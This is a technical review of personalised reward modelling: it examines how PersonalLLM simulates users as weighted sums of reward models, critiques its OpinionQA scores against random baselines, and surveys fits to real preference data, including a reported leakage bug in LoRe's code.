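The strongest argument for the weighted sum is that it is linear in the scores but not in the text, because each base reward model is a large neural network that can score responses in complicated ways. One model's scores might peak at 100 words and another's at 800, each falling by the square of the distance from its peak. A user who weights the two equally would like 450 words best, so adding scores can produce a preference for a middle length. Similarly, if a base model were trained on people who want short code and long medical advice, every user who weights it heavily would share that pattern.

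Adding up simple scores can come close to matching a neural reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward that is a weighted sum of scores on a written rubric. For two of the three language models compared, Gemma and Qwen, the sum agreed with neural reward models about as closely as those reward models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for the third, GPT-OSS. According to the paper, closer agreement isn't necessarily an improvement, since neural reward models can reward faults such as flattery.

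Bose and colleagues defend the weighted sum by its track record in recommender systems. These systems start from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of its cells are empty. They treat the table as low-rank, meaning that each rating is a weighted sum of a few underlying factors of the item, with weights specific to the user.

PersonalLLM has 83,216 responses, so a table of 10,000 users' opinions of them would contain 832 million numbers. A weighted sum needs only ten scores per response and ten weights per user, or about 930,000 numbers in total. A chatbot has to estimate only ten weights for a new user, which it might do from a few dozen choices. Adding the square of each model's score and the product of every pair of scores would make it possible to represent users who care about balance and moderation, but the chatbot would then have to estimate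 65 weights for each user.

However, a film recommender learns its factors from viewers' choices, so those factors describe how viewers actually differ. PersonalLLM's ten reward models instead come from developers who were each trying to capture what people like in general. The success of low-rank models is therefore a good reason to add up scores, but a much weaker reason to think these ten are the right ones.

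## Comparing the simulated population with survey answers

Zollo and colleagues directly compared their simulated users with real people once, using OpinionQA, a set of American opinion-survey questions with answers from thousands of people. Their simulated population matched those answers better than the language models in the original OpinionQA study did, but a population answering at random would also score well on the measure they used.

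PersonalLLM uses OpinionQA's questions because a large and varied group of people had already answered them, and because their topics, from economics to romance, are about as broad as those of its own prompts. PersonalLLM also argues that a simulated population can score well only if its members agree and disagree on the same questions as people do.

### The survey and the score

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. One asks how worried people are about computer programs making hiring decisions. Pew also recorded respondents' age, income, religion and other traits, so the team could calculate what share of the whole country, or of any of 60 demographic groups, chose each answer.

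The team gave each language model a question and treated the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) as if they were the shares of people choosing each answer, because a language model has no population of respondents.

The answers usually form a scale, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". If everyone in the country says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer than one that says "not at all", and the score should reflect this. Santurkar and colleagues number the options in order and use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement along the scale that would turn one set of shares into the other. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate it, by adding up the gaps between cumulative shares:

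$$W(H, S) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \bigl|F_H(k) - F_S(k)\bigr|$$

Here $H$ is the human distribution, $S$ is the simulated one, $N$ is the number of options, and $F(k)$ is the share of people who choose option $k$ or an earlier one. With four options, the distance is largest when all the people are at one end of the scale and all the simulated users are at the other. Everyone then has to move three steps, so the distance is 3. Dividing by $N - 1$ puts every question on the same footing, and the representativeness score is the average over all $M$ questions:

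$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{q=1}^{M} \left(1 - \frac{W(H_q, S_q)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 1. The score excludes refusals to answer because they have no position on the scale. An option such as "neither" or "about the same" that is listed last goes in the middle of the scale, and the gaps in the first formula must then be weighted by the distance between neighbouring options.

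Zollo and colleagues describe the score as 1 minus the distance and don't mention the division. They almost certainly divided, because they say they followed earlier work, and the language models' scores in their tables match the original ones to within about 0.001.

### What the simulated users scored

Zollo and colleagues say they "surveyed" their simulated users but don't explain how. Presumably they gave the ten reward models each question as a prompt and each answer option as a response, then recorded the option with the highest weighted total score as the user's answer. They don't state the concentration parameter or the number of users for this test.

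The procedure matters because reward models learn to score chatbots' replies, and "not too worried" is a strange reply for a chatbot. A reward model might score it low because it is curt, or because a chatbot shouldn't claim to have worries, and neither reason has much to do with how the labellers felt about hiring software. Very short answers can also produce erratic scores. For example, one reward model ranked "Sports bra" as the greatest thing ever.

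The population scored 0.839 against the US as a whole, higher than any of the nine language models in the original study. Zollo and colleagues also compared it with each of the 60 demographic groups and report that it represented 59 of them better than the language models did. The table shows a selection of the results, with two of OpenAI's models for comparison.

| Group | Simulated users | ada | text-davinci-003 |
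|---|---|---|---|
| Never married | 0.841 | 0.828 | 0.700 |
| Moderate | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.706 |
| Democrat | 0.834 | 0.804 | 0.719 |
| Less than high school | 0.832 | 0.835 | 0.685 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.699 |
| Republican | 0.812 | 0.805 | 0.680 |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.662 |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.693 |

The exception is people who didn't finish high school, and the 59 groups include a tie with ada among the very conservative. Ada's scores are surprisingly high for a small model trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. They range from 0.781 to 0.835, compared with 0.803 to 0.841 for the simulated users. In a typical group, the simulated users lead ada by 0.01 to 0.02.

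The much more capable text-davinci-003 does far worse because it typically puts more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer, which is scored as if nearly everyone in the country agreed. A population that follows ten different reward models will seldom be so concentrated on one answer, so much of its lead over text-davinci-003 probably comes from combining the answers of ten models instead of using one.

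Santurkar and colleagues also scored groups of people, and all 60 groups resembled the country as a whole more closely than any of the nine models did. Most of the models matched the country about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change, and 0.839 is only slightly higher than the best model's score. Zollo and colleagues say 0.839 is nearly as high as the scores of some large demographic groups.

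### How newer models do

All nine models date from before March 2023, and later ones seem to align considerably better. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports alignment with American demographic groups on a scale of 0 to 100. The second version of Claude 3.5 scored between about 89 and 94, Qwen 2.5 72B between 87 and 90, and Llama 3.2 90B between 84 and 88. The much smaller OLMo 2 7B scored only 62 to 69. These scores are comparable with 0.839 only if the questions and the distance measure are the same, so they are a rough guide at best.

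Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, offer a firmer comparison because they use the same formula, though on 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA. They trained a small network on the answers of some demographic groups, then gave it 15 of a new group's answers and had it predict the rest. It scored between 0.92 and 0.946 with the better of two language models supplying its input. Training on other Americans' answers to the same questions gave it a large advantage. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) gives better evidence that models learn something general from surveys. Fine-tuning four language models on survey answers brought their OpinionQA answers closer to people's, even in polls on topics missing from the training data.

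PersonalLLM's reward models had no such training, and Zollo and colleagues were not trying to build the best predictor of polls. But their score of 0.839 is high only compared with the scores of the other models in their comparison.

### What random answers would score

Suppose people's answers to a four-point question split 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent, and a simulated population picks uniformly at random, so each option gets 25 per cent. The cumulative shares are 10, 40 and 80 per cent for people, and 25, 50 and 75 per cent for the simulated population. The gaps are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and they add up to 0.30. Dividing by 3 gives 0.10, so the random population scores 0.90.

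| Simulated population | Shares (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to people | 10, 30, 40, 20 | 1.00 |
| Uniformly random | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.90 |
| People's shares in reverse order | 20, 40, 30, 10 | 0.87 |
| All choose people's favourite answer | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 0.77 |
| All choose the first answer | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 |

One simulated population scores 0.87 here with opinions that lean the opposite way from real people's, and another scores 0.77 with the right favourite answer but no dissenters. *RADIUS* (2026), a set of tests for simulated surveys, shows that this kind of reversal happens in practice. In its large-scale reproduction of another team's simulator, improving a distribution score often went with getting people's favourite option wrong.

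Random choice would also score well in a population built like PersonalLLM's. If every user followed one of ten reward models, and each reward model picked an option at random, the population would average about 0.86 on this question. With only ten independent choices, the shares would be less even than 25 per cent each, but usually still spread out.

Random answers do less well when people agree. If people answer 70, 20, 7 and 3 per cent, a uniform population scores only 0.64. It never scores below 0.5, because the worst case is a question where everyone picks the same end of the scale, and uniform answers are on average half the scale away from that end. Zollo and colleagues are right that a nearly perfect score requires a population to agree and disagree in the same places as people, but a population that is equally divided on everything could score 0.839 if the questions divided people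 enough.

Zollo and colleagues leave out an important number, the score that uniform answers would get across OpinionQA. Zhao, Dang and Grover included a uniform baseline on their 500 contentious questions. Alpaca 7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, scored about the same as the baseline, and Llama 2 13B Chat scored lower. Uniform answers presumably score better on contentious questions, so the baseline could be lower on the full set.

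Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect it to be close to the scores of simple models like ada. They asked 43 language models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the models favoured certain answer letters, especially A. When they shuffled the answers and averaged over the orders, models without instruction training gave almost uniform answers to every question, whether or not people did. GPT-4's answers were the closest to people's, but they were nearer to the census than to uniform answers on only 6 of the 25 questions. Reward models that score each option separately can't have this letter bias, but they may favour some wordings for equally irrelevant reasons.

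A better score would start from the random baseline. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, do this for 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, by setting uniform answers at 0 and a perfect match at 100. They use total variation distance, the share of people who would have to change their answer, which ignores the order of the options. Of 45 models, the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The same adjustment works for the representativeness score:

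$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - u}{1 - u}$$

where $u$ is what uniform answers score on the same questions. If $u$ were 0.80, PersonalLLM's 0.839 would be about 20 per cent of the way from random answers to a perfect match. If $u$ were 0.83, it would be about 5 per cent of the way, and if $u$ were 0.85, the simulated population would be worse than random. Anyone with the survey data can calculate $u$ without running a single model.

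### One population and sixty groups

Zollo and colleagues compared the same simulated population with every group, so the 60 group scores aren't 60 separate successes. No part of that population represents Republicans or people over 65. The scores vary only because the groups' own answers differ, and they vary by less than 0.04. Zollo and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested their simulated users for bias or for fit to any particular subgroup.

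The scores could also follow this pattern without any resemblance in opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that language models seem to best represent the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. In the polls behind OpinionQA, the answers closest to uniform come from people on low incomes among the income groups, moderates among the political groups, and Protestants and Catholics among the religious groups. The answers furthest from uniform come from people over 65 among the age groups and widowed people among the marital groups. PersonalLLM's scores mostly follow the same order. Its users match people earning under $30,000 and moderates best in the income and political groups, and match people over 65 and widowed people worst in the age and marital groups. The religious groups follow it less closely, with Catholics second to people of no particular religion and Protestants tied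 with agnostics for third.

This doesn't prove that the simulated users answer almost at random. A population close to the national average would also match moderates better than people at either extreme. The ranking also seems to depend more on the groups than on what is simulating them. Although ada works in an entirely different way, it has the same best and worst groups for age and marital status, and both systems score lowest on Orthodox Christians. Small groups are also harder for any population to match, because shares calculated from few respondents are noisy.

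Showing that PersonalLLM can represent particular groups would take a different experiment. Santurkar and colleagues tried prompting language models to answer as members of 22 groups, which helped most models a little but left the gaps between groups in place. PersonalLLM's users have no description to change, but a researcher could change how popular each reward model is. If $\pi_{g,b}$ is the share of group $g$ that follows model $b$, and each user follows a single model, the group's simulated answers to question $q$ are

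$$S_{g,q} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \pi_{g,b}\, V_{b,q}$$

where $V_{b,q}$ puts all its weight on the option that model $b$ scores highest. The researcher would choose the ten shares that best match, say, Republicans on half of the questions, then test them on the other half. If they matched Republicans no better than the original equal shares did, the ten models would contain little that distinguishes Republicans from anyone else. On questions where all ten choose the same option, no shares could help.

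### Matching totals without matching people

A simulated population could get a perfect representativeness score even if its members combine opinions in ways that no real person does. Suppose half the country supports stricter gun laws, and the same half supports higher taxes on the rich. A simulation that picks each answer with a separate coin toss gets both totals right and scores 1, but half its members support one policy and oppose the other, which no real person in the example does.

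*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests language models as survey respondents and scores both the distributions of their answers and the correlations between them. The simple baseline that did best on distributions did worst on correlations. Another baseline, a Gaussian copula, reproduces both the share of respondents choosing each answer and the rank correlations between questions, without a language model. PersonalLLM's users have correlated answers because the same weights determine all of a user's answers, and it would be easy to check whether the correlations resemble those in Pew's data. These correlations matter because personalisation relies on using a person's earlier choices to help predict later ones.

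One simulator can also be better at matching totals while another is better at matching individuals. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared four language models that simulated the same respondents. Claude made the smallest errors in predicting individuals' answers, but GPT came closer to people on several measures of the overall distribution. To tell these apart, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses real answers shuffled among respondents as a baseline. Shuffling leaves the totals unchanged, so this baseline would score a perfect 1 for representativeness even though it gives people one another's opinions. The simulated users don't correspond to particular people in OpinionQA, so testing them individually requires data in which the same people make many choices.

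The result also depends on which distance measure is used. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared language models' answers to a security survey with those of human experts. The models' answers looked close to the experts' under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, but most looked poor under a chi-square measure. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of simulated reactions to shopping promotions, reports several measures, including whether the simulated average is right and whether it rises and falls across conditions as it does for people. Adding the second of these to PersonalLLM would be useful, because a uniform population has the same average answer to every four-point question and so couldn't track changes in people's averages, however well it scored on distance.

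There is a larger gap between holding an opinion and liking a chatbot's answer. Someone who is very worried about hiring software might still want a chatbot to give both sides of the argument, and two people who disagree about it might both prefer the shorter reply. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether opinions measured by multiple choice carry over to a model's longer writing. They present OpinionQA as a way to understand models and warn against using it as a target. PersonalLLM's simulated users choose among eight long answers to the same request, and OpinionQA contains no human choices of that kind.

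## Fitting the same kind of model to real people's choices

Datasets of real choices can show whether a weighted sum of shared reward functions describes how people choose between a chatbot's answers. If it does, weights fitted to some of a person's choices should predict that person's other choices better than a single standard for everybody or a stranger's weights would. On PRISM and Community Alignment, where real people judged chatbots' answers, the fitted weights mostly haven't predicted choices better than those alternatives.

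### From choices to weights

Fitting runs the formula for a simulated user backwards, because a researcher with real data knows the choices and has to find the weights. For each choice $t$, the researcher takes base model $b$'s score for the response the person picked and subtracts its score for the one they turned down. If $d_{t,b}$ is that difference, the Bradley–Terry model gives the person's choice a probability of

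$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_b w_b\, d_{t,b}}}$$

Logistic regression finds the weights that make the person's choices jointly most probable. Suppose there are two base models and the person has made three choices. The last three columns show how probable each choice is under three possible sets of weights.

| Choice | First model's difference | Second model's difference | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Weights 5 and 2 |
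|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 80% | 40% | over 99% |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 60% | 20% | 73% |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 45% | 90% | 73% |
| All three | | | 22% | 7% | 53% |

Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make the three choices about three times as probable as weights of 0.2 and 0.8 do, so this person probably follows the first model more closely. Weights of 5 and 2 make the choices even more probable, partly because they are larger. Fitted weights don't have to add up to one. Their ratio describes the person's taste, and their size describes how consistently the person acts on it.

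Nothing in the example limits the size of the weights. Weights of 50 and 20 would make all three choices almost certain, but three choices are too few to show that anyone is that consistent. Researchers therefore add a penalty that keeps the weights near zero, or near the population's average, until the person has made enough choices to justify moving them.

Estimating a person's weights precisely can take many choices. If the base models' score differences have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to one another, the standard error of each weight is at least $2/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ choices, or about 0.5 after 15 choices and 0.2 after 100. A weight of 1 is already a fairly strong taste, because a difference of one standard deviation on that model moves the person from indifference to choosing the favoured response 73 per cent of the time. Fifteen choices can therefore reveal only strong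 tastes, and correlated base models like PersonalLLM's make the estimates less precise.

To test the weights, researchers hold back some of each person's choices and measure pairwise accuracy, the share of those held-out pairs in which the fitted model picks the response the person preferred. The fitted model may beat an existing reward model only because it has learned something that everyone in the dataset likes. A global reward model trained on the same people's choices would learn that too, so it is a fairer baseline. A further check is to predict one person's choices with another's weights, since equal accuracy would mean the weights aren't personal.

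### Learning the base functions as well

Most researchers who fit weights to people learn the weights together with a reward basis, a small set of reward functions, from many users' choices. They don't use existing reward models as the base functions.

LoRe, the method from Bose and colleagues, starts from an existing reward model with its final scoring step removed. What remains turns a prompt and a response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The reward for user $u$ is

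$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^{\top} V w_u$$

where $e(x, y)$ is the embedding and $V$ is a table of numbers with 4,096 rows and $K$ columns. Each column converts the embedding into one score, so the $K$ columns do the job of PersonalLLM's ten reward models. LoRe's weights $w_u$ are never negative and add up to one, like PersonalLLM's. Training adjusts $V$ and everyone's weights together. For a new user, $V$ stays fixed and only the $K$ weights need estimating.

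On PRISM, Bose and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.0 per cent for LoRe and 62.5 per cent for a global reward model, although participants supplied fewer than four training examples each on average. They also tested LoRe on 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Trained on 100 examples from each worker, LoRe scored 65.6 per cent and the global model 60.0. With 150 examples, they scored 66.5 and 63.7. LoRe's lead halved with the extra data, so part of the earlier lead probably came from the global model having too little data. A more serious problem for the PRISM result is a fault later found in LoRe's code.

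PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, uses the same kind of sum but allows negative weights. It arranges the training data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then finds a few patterns that reproduce most of the entries. These patterns initialise the base functions, which further training refines. For a new user, PReF runs a penalised logistic regression like the one above. Each question is about the pair of responses that would reduce the method's uncertainty most. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

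*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* claims that about ten answers are enough to learn a user's reward function. The evidence for that number comes from users simulated by language models. Responses tailored to these users beat untailored ones 77 per cent of the time after five answers, 83 per cent after ten and 85 per cent after twenty. The results on PRISM also rely on simulated judgements. The paper's method, PReF, needs many people to judge the same responses, which PRISM's participants seldom did, so the researchers used language models to produce 50 new labels for each prompt.

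In the one test with people, 28 volunteers each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF fitted weights to each volunteer's first 15 choices. In the last 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default response and a version tailored to those weights. Volunteers preferred the tailored version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6 per cent. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 comparisons were independent, which probably means that the method worked much better for some volunteers than for others.

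This is the most encouraging result for simulated users in this line of work, because PReF learned its base functions entirely from role-played users and those functions were still useful with real people. But a win over GPT-4o's default doesn't show that the weights captured each volunteer's own preferences. If most of the volunteers liked shorter answers, a method that shortened everyone's answers would have won too. Showing volunteers some responses tailored to another volunteer's weights would separate the effect of individual preferences from that of shared ones.

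### Splitting shared taste from personal taste

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to make this separation. It keeps LoRe's formula, allows negative weights, and splits each person's weights into two parts:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Everyone shares $\bar{w}$, and $\delta_u$ is person $u$'s deviation from it. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a global reward model, so any resulting drop in accuracy measures what the personal part contributed. The preprint applies the method to Community Alignment and PRISM.

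The test on Community Alignment used 200 people who had judged responses in English, with a median of 225 pairs each. Skywork, the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings, picked the preferred response 64.0 per cent of the time, and the full method reached 67.0 per cent. Removing the personal part changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so almost all the improvement came from tastes the annotators shared. Removing the penalty on the personal weights didn't help. Neither did taking a larger group who had supplied plenty of data and looking only at the 37 people in it with at least 250 pairs.

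They then tried to fit the model to 60 people whose choices were not used in training. The table shows accuracy before and after adding personal weights.

| Pairs from the new person | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal weights never helped, and with few pairs they seem to have fitted noise. The shared weights worked as well for these new people as for the people in the training data.

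The results on PRISM were similar. Its 1,029 participants had a median of only 15 held-out pairs each. A shared direction learned from their choices raised accuracy from 59.0 to 63.3 per cent. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's weights did.

On Community Alignment, picking a response by its word count was right 50.8 per cent of the time, so these annotators had almost no common preference about length. PersonalLLM's simulated users don't have one either, which makes them more realistic in this respect. The preferences that people share in one dataset may not apply as well to another. The direction learned from PRISM scored 59.8 per cent on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6 for the existing reward model and 70.5 for the direction learned from Community Alignment itself. The two datasets differ in their prompts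 and chatbots as well as their people, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups have different values.

### Would the method have found personal tastes?

A result of zero could mean that people's tastes don't differ much, or that the method can't detect the differences. Eldagla and colleagues ran two controls to find out which.

The first used 60 artificial users with known tastes. Each liked some of ten traits and disliked others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, and a formula decided which response each user preferred. A global model predicted 52 per cent of the choices, and a user's own weights predicted 91 per cent. Averaged over four runs, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, compared with about zero for real people.

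The artificial users were an easy case, though, because sorting the 60 of them into two opposed groups accounts for nearly all the accuracy, and real people are unlikely to divide so neatly. With just one base function, Reward Basis Decomposition still predicted 89 per cent of the choices, even though a single function with a positive or negative weight can rank responses in only two ways, one the reverse of the other. The two groups also account for the 40-point advantage. If they are equal in size, a stranger's weights predict 89 per cent of choices correctly when the stranger is in the same group and 11 per cent otherwise, for an average of 50 per cent.

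LoRe's weights can't be negative, so with only one base function it gives every user the same ranking, and it scored 51 per cent. With two functions it caught up, scoring 89 per cent.

For the second control, the team removed any existing preference along one direction in PRISM's own embeddings, then added an artificial preference that pointed one way for half the users and the opposite way for the rest. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54 per cent without the artificial preference to 83 per cent with it. PRISM therefore has enough data to detect a personal preference of that kind.

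But the planted taste was very strong, at half the typical distance between the embeddings of two responses. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two responses typically differ along a randomly chosen direction by only about 1/64 of that distance, so the planted signal was about 32 times as large as a typical difference. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the real data could contain weaker tastes.

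Neither control can show whether the embedding captures what people disagree about, because both write the taste directly into the embedding. Skywork's developers trained the reward model to give each response one score for everybody. That training favors features that predict general quality and may discard features that some people like and others dislike. Repeating the experiment with embeddings from an ordinary language model would help settle the question, since all the results so far depend on one reward model.

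Lack of data is a reasonable explanation for the PRISM result, but a weaker one for Community Alignment, which was designed to include contrasting responses and many choices from each person. The 225 pairs per person overstate the amount of information, since one choice among several responses produces several pairs. Even so, if people differed greatly in ways this method can represent, personal weights should have begun to help those with the most data.

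### A fault in LoRe's code

The same preprint reports that LoRe's public code formatted the preferred and rejected responses differently. It passed the preferred response to the language model as ordinary text, but the rejected one as a Python list, with square brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets. The held-out data had the same formatting difference, so testing didn't expose the problem.

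Eldagla and colleagues obtained an accuracy of about 98 per cent with the fault in place and about 59 per cent after correcting it, the same as the existing reward model. They also found that the code had extracted the wrong numbers for the existing model's scoring step, which LoRe uses as a reference during training. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe was right on 99.5 per cent of its training pairs but only 61 per cent of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training pairs.

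According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers said in private correspondence that the formatting fault had affected their published accuracies. It is unclear by how much, since the published figure for PRISM was 71.0 per cent, not 98. The preprint also doesn't say whether the fault affected LoRe's results on PersonalLLM's simulated users. LoRe's reported 8.5-point lead over a global model is not good evidence that it captures individual tastes until someone repeats the PRISM experiment with corrected code and the original division of users.

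### Other methods on PRISM

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different approach in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They trained several kinds of personalised reward model on 1,232 PRISM participants and adapted them to 139 others. Besides LoRe and PReF, they tested PAL, the ideal-point method from Chen and colleagues, and VPL, which uses a neural network to summarise a user's past choices as a list of numbers. They first reported results for one test pair per person, then for all the test pairs.

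| Reward model | One pair per person | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Separate small network per user | 52.8% | 49.7% |

The global model came first in both columns. The first column exaggerates its accuracy and lead, because a score based on 139 pairs has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Across all the test pairs, the best personalised method was less than two points behind. Personalisation doesn't seem to have helped, but it doesn't seem to have done much harm either, except in the methods that had to learn nearly everything from one person's few choices.

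This experiment partly answers the objection about embeddings. Rezk and colleagues didn't freeze the language model, so training could have brought out whatever features distinguished one person from another. But the model had only half a billion parameters, and a larger one might have learned more of them. They also altered PReF to score one response at a time, and some of the methods may have performed worse because their settings didn't suit them. They attribute the gap between their results and earlier claims partly to published code that doesn't reproduce the published numbers, and partly to studies that didn't compare their methods with a global model.

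Personalisation worked much better on Reddit summaries. PAL picked the preferred summary 87.0 per cent of the time and LoRe 82.6 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for the global model. Training used ten people with about 2,100 choices each, and the 31 new people had 100 each, so the methods may need a lot of data per person.

The scores may also be high because the labels follow a simple rule, such as a preference for long or short summaries. Rezk and colleagues describe these preferences as binary and stylistic, and the scores are far above the 66.5 per cent that LoRe achieved with real workers' comparisons of Reddit summaries. If the labels do follow such a rule, the experiment shows that weighted sums can recover tastes built to be simple, which the tests with artificial users had already shown.

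### Predicting choices and writing answers

Developers want to know a user's weights so that a chatbot can write answers the user likes. Rezk and colleagues found that a method's accuracy at predicting choices was a poor guide to how well it would help with this. They steered a language model by adding each reward model's reward to the language model's own score for each possible next token, and checked whether the combined score ranked the user's preferred response higher. On PRISM, the Kendall correlation between a method's original accuracy and its accuracy with the combined score was only 0.17 to 0.29.

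They also built a test from researchers' papers, in which the system reads an abstract and has to write the title its author would have chosen. LoRe picked the author's title from a pair 66 per cent of the time, and the global model did so 85 per cent of the time. But when each reward model steered a language model with seven billion parameters, both sets of titles scored 46.0 on ROUGE-1, which measures the words shared with the real titles on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the methods, predictive accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with this score.

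Giving the language model similar examples from the same author's past work raised the score to 48.9 without any reward model. This may be evidence of an author-specific effect, but examples from any author would also show the model what academic titles look like.

When Rezk and colleagues used the global model to score titles it had helped to write, it rated them above unsteered ones 99.9 per cent of the time. This greatly overstated the improvement, since the steered titles were only marginally closer to what the authors wrote. PersonalLLM's simulated users are also sums of reward models, so a chatbot trained on their scores and judged by the same scores could show a similarly overstated improvement.

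### Where people's own choices did help

Some studies have found that a language model predicts a person better after seeing that person's choices. These studies don't fit weights, but they provide evidence on whether people differ in ways that weights could capture.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, had a language model suggest reasons for a user's past choices, keep the reasons that helped predict other choices, and turn them into a short description of the user. They then gave the description and some of the user's choices to a language model acting as a judge. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, the judge was 62.0 per cent accurate. The best comparison judge, which had a running list of facts about the user, was 57.6 per cent accurate.

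The description seems to have contributed little at that model size. Past choices alone also gave 62.0 per cent, and the description alone gave 53.7, lower than the judge's score with no information about the user. The margins of error were about four points because the test group had only 89 people. On PRISM, which had 378 test users, the gain was smaller (3.4 points) but less likely to be due to chance.

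Still, the judge had a lot of room to improve, because Ryan and colleagues had kept only the pairs on which five language model judges disagreed, and any judge of this kind would start close to guessing on those. An ordinary reward model trained on other people's choices from the same websites, with no information about the user, scored 71.5 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 63.5 on PRISM. Adding the descriptions raised these scores to 72.2 and 64.0, well within the margins of error. Across six combinations of dataset and model size, adding descriptions and examples to the reward model made little difference either way. As in the experiments with fitted weights, personal information added very little to a good global model.

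Ryan and colleagues did find something personal in the descriptions. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. Another language model judged that the description inferred from a participant's data matched that participant's statement 56 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen participant's statement about 47 per cent of the time. The better match might come from the participants' prompts rather than their choices, since someone who asks several questions about religion reveals an interest in it before choosing any answer.

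*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected unusually rich data on each person. Its 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements comparing pairs of chatbot answers, half on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They could prefer either answer or stay neutral, and they later watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. A language model predicted each annotator's judgements on 60 other pairs from between one and eight of their past judgements, sometimes with these explanations.

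Accuracy was up to 9.9 points higher than for the same kind of judge with no examples. The explanations helped most, while records of how the annotator had moved around the screen often made predictions worse. This suggests that a choice alone leaves out much of what makes a judgement personal, since it doesn't show which of the many differences between two answers mattered. Fitting a weighted sum to choices alone requires inferring this from the pattern across many pairs.

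The 9.9-point gain is the best result among many combinations of model, information and number of examples, and He and colleagues drew only one random set of examples per annotator in each combination. Part of the gain may also come from patterns the model could learn from any annotator's examples, such as how often people choose the neutral option.

Annotators who often stayed neutral on one task also tended to do so on another. Among the ten people who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, the correlation was 0.73. Annotators who stayed neutral more often, or who departed from the consensus, were harder to predict. PersonalLLM doesn't simulate neutral choices, because its users always have a favourite.

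The PersonalLLM experiments in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* also favoured adapting to the user, but they simulated the users with reward models. PRISM-X found a gap between participants' own consistency and the accuracy of a model simulating them, which is a better reason to think that the fits to real people are missing something.

### Fitting weights to the existing reward models

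None of these studies tests PersonalLLM's construction directly. LoRe, PReF and Reward Basis Decomposition all learn their own base functions, and the prompted judges have no weights. A direct test would keep PersonalLLM's ten reward models fixed and fit weights on their scores to real people's choices, but nobody seems to have published one.

Fitting this kind of model to real people's choices would not be expensive. Eldagla and colleagues spent less than $15 on GPU time for about 113,000 runs of an eight-billion-parameter model, including about 80,000 for the PRISM and Community Alignment responses. PersonalLLM's ten reward models are about that size or smaller, so scoring the same responses with all of them would cost around $100 at the same rate. The fitting itself would run on a laptop.

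Community Alignment is the better place to start, because many of its annotators judged the same prompts. A researcher would put the ten reward models' scores on a common scale, fit one shared set of weights to everyone's choices, and then let each person's weights differ from the shared set. The researcher would then predict each person's held-out choices three times, using that person's own weights, the shared weights and another person's weights. The researcher could also run the fit both with and without allowing negative weights, to see whether it matters that PersonalLLM rules them out.

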